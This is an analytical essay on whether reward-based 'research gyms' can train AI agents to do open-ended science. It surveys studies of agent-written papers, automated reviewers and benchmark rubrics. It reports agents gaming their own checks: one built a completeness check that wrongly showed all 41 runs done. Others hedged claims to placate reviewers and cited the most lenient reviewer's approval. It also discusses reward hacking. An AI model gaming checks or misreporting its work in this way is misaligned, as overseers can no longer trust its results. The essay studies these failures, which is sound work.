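A gym could reward an ablation by scoring the agent's claim about the result instead of the model. The agent would state that removing a component changes the loss by less than some amount, and the evaluator would check this with new runs. But an agent can make any number of true claims that nobody needs, such as that removing a comment from the code leaves the loss unchanged.

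### Good engineering and rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do the parts of research that a score doesn't measure. In what they call shadow evaluations, an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors review the result. The authors know the problem well, and the agent cannot find their answer online. Each agent was built on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model calls, and GPU time for experiments.

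The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The literature reviews impressed the reviewers, who thought the initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But they gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

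The detector paper shows how a higher score can fail to amount to a research contribution. The agent's detector beat two established ones on synthetic data, which the reviewers called the paper's only respectable result. A gym with that benchmark would have recorded a success. But the agent did not compare the detector with the other two on real data, where its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.60. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The agent also tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewers called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

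The detector failed partly because it did not generalize, a familiar problem that a better gym would have caught by testing on real data. That test would still have missed the faulty inference, because no metric depended on it.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The lead researchers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They reran the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent program and saw most of the same failures, although this agent found a real-world dataset. Neither model is among the strongest today.

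The rejections were not due to dishonesty. The researchers found no significant reward hacking, and the agents tended to drop attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Experts can also misjudge an idea when they see only a description of it. In an earlier study, reviewers rated research ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics and did not reveal who had written them. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the idea's source. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

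| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Their final scores were also lower, but with so few ideas those differences could be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models would propose.

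The result supports the second premise of the argument for gyms. Running an experiment revealed weaknesses that experienced reviewers had missed on paper, and the scores before execution were mostly poor predictors of the scores afterwards. A gym requires an agent to run its idea and report a number, so weaknesses that could go unnoticed in a well-written proposal are more likely to show.

### Follow-ups that nobody has written yet

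*Into the Unknown*, the benchmark in which agents write follow-ups to scientists' papers, is larger than the shadow evaluations, with 15 research directions. About half have no single metric to improve. In one, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, and has to decide which experiments would show this.

None of the 135 submissions met every condition, but that result makes them look worse than they were. A single failed item fails a paper, and 128 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a timestamped plan or the logs for each seed. But 83 also missed the scientific targets, and 90 described a method that did not match the code. The table shows the results for five of the nine agents.

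| Agent | Integrity items passed | Research items passed | Papers that passed the integrity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 |

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead may owe something to grading its own work.

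Welleck and the other researchers read the logs of 64 submissions and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to run a set of experiments at two settings but scheduled four of them at only one. It then built its completeness check from the schedule instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though those four experiments never ran at the second setting. A gym's evaluator is outside the agent's control, which protects the score from this kind of mistake, but in open-ended work the agent has to write many of the checks itself.

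*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) catalogues 45 kinds of failure in 800 research runs and concludes that outcome-only benchmarks cannot certify that agents are reliable enough for science.

### Few new concepts from 936 agents

The twelve-week experiment that Maier describes, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, gives the broadest view of what agents produce with more freedom. People in 35 laboratories chose the topics and budgets, and the agents ran the experiments, posted 936 papers to a shared server and reviewed each other's work. Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and other agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of the papers reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents did produce the kind of result that a search by score discards.

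The agents' papers contained fewer new ideas than papers written for leading conferences. Researchers compared 125 of the agents' papers on continual learning with 166 conference papers on the same subject. Of the conference papers, 90% presented a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, and 76% included a fix that beat the strongest baseline. For the agents' papers, the figures were 20% and 11%. Most of the agents' papers only diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agent had built.

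This comparison disadvantages the agents, because the conferences had already rejected most of the human papers they received, while nobody had filtered the agents' papers in the same way. In a separate comparison with human preprints, two Gemini models scored the agents' papers only 0.39 points lower on novelty and about two points higher on rigour, on a ten-point scale. The advantage in rigour came entirely from one laboratory with a structured pipeline for replicating results. Even so, the low share of fixes is notable, because research gyms train and test agents to beat a baseline, and these agents seldom did so when nobody had set it as the goal.

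### Does AI progress need open-ended research?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, but they object that most evidence for it comes from tasks with easily checked answers. Their own main evidence so far is the shadow evaluations, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped lead.

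Those evaluations are evidence of a gap, but two papers written at about the same time cannot show that it is growing. *Into the Unknown* suggests that agents are getting better at open-ended work too. Claude Opus's score on the research items rose from 60% in version 4.8 to 80% in version 5.5. Whether the gap is growing depends on how one compares such a rise with progress on the speedrun, and the two have no common unit.

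OpenAI's figures show rapid progress on tasks that researchers hand to agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimates that its agents completed 23% of research tasks without human help in March and 46% in October, counting tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

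These figures measure how much work researchers can delegate. They don't measure how often that work led to a finding, and OpenAI doesn't claim that they do. Its post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI also expects overall progress to be slower than the growth in code and experiments, because research has other bottlenecks.

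Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Nothing in the shadow evaluations contradicts this. If most algorithmic progress comes from improving known metrics, agents could speed it up a great deal without ever writing a paper that an expert would accept. But agents that don't come up with new questions and concepts will speed it up less if it depends on occasional ones. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research, which is probably the most important uncertainty in the dispute.

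### Adding a second measure

A gym's designer could try to reward what the metric leaves out by adding another score. One option is a bonus for novelty:

$$R = \frac{g}{\tau} + \lambda N$$

Here $g$ is the gain, $\tau$ is the seed noise, $N$ is a novelty rating out of 10 and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\lambda = 2$, an idea that a judge rates one point more novel can perform worse by twice the seed noise and still earn the same reward. In Si and colleagues' study, the AI ideas led by 0.87 points on novelty before execution, which would earn a bonus of about 1.7 times the seed noise, but that lead was gone after execution. A model trained on this reward would therefore learn to write proposals that sound new.

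Giving the bonus only to ideas with a confirmed gain would remove most of the agent's incentive to propose ideas just because they are different. But correct ablations and informative failures would then get no reward.

Rubrics work better when an expert writes them for one research question, as in *Into the Unknown*. The agents saw all the conditions in advance and still could not meet them, so the rubrics are not easy to satisfy superficially. Training a model on them would be a much harder test of this, but nobody has yet reported doing so. The strict version of the rubrics would be useless as a reward for GRPO, because every paper would score zero.

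Rewarding the share of items passed would give the model something to learn from, but it would learn the easiest items first, such as supplying the missing files. GPT-6 Astra already passes 84% of the research items, yet none of its 15 papers meets the scientist's full standard. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) lists "metric fixation" among five ways that automated research goes wrong, and says it becomes a problem only when several criteria matter.

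The remaining option is to have a model review the whole paper. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents from early 2026 write 117 computer-science papers. An automated reviewer from Stanford scored the papers from the manuscripts alone, and a panel of agents scored them after also inspecting the code and logs. The researchers then checked the papers against the experiments by hand.

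| Source of papers | Score from manuscript only | Score with code and logs | Text does not match experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |
| Accepted ICLR 2025 papers | 5.59 | – | – |
| Rejected ICLR 2025 papers | 5.34 | – | – |

On manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers look about as good as the average human submission and much better than Codex's. Its lead over Codex nearly disappears when the code and logs are also considered. The researchers judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference.

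The manuscript-only reviewer barely separates good human papers from bad ones. Its average scores for accepted and rejected papers differ by 0.25 points, while human reviewers' scores differ by 1.52. The researchers infer from its reviews that it would accept 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. It is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to accept a good paper as a bad one, which is close to the ratio for The AI Scientist's automated reviewer. Using the manuscript-only reviewer as a reward would mostly encourage better presentation.

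The two agents in the shadow evaluations were already adapting to their reviewers without any training. They could consult several automated reviewers, most of which were critical. When a reviewer criticized the basis of the work, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiment. One reviewer was much more lenient than the rest, and both agents cited its approval in their final reports.

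The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case a reviewer could provide a useful reward. They add that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

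Reviewers do better when they can run the code. In the experiment with 936 agents, referees who read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. The scripts overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of 156 major criticisms and 24 of 120 minor ones. An evaluator can test a criticism written as a script, and an agent cannot answer it with a caveat. The test only establishes whether a claim is true, so whether the claim is worth knowing remains the reviewer's opinion.

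If a gym does use a model's reviews as a reward, its designers could update the reviewer model during training, as Lin and colleagues did with LM2LM's predictor. The designers would need experts to read the papers that the model rates highest. Si and colleagues paid $50 per review and collected four or five for each project, so four reviews each for 100 papers would cost about $20,000. That is affordable compared with the cost of the experiments, but experts disagree often enough that four reviews may not settle whether a paper is good.
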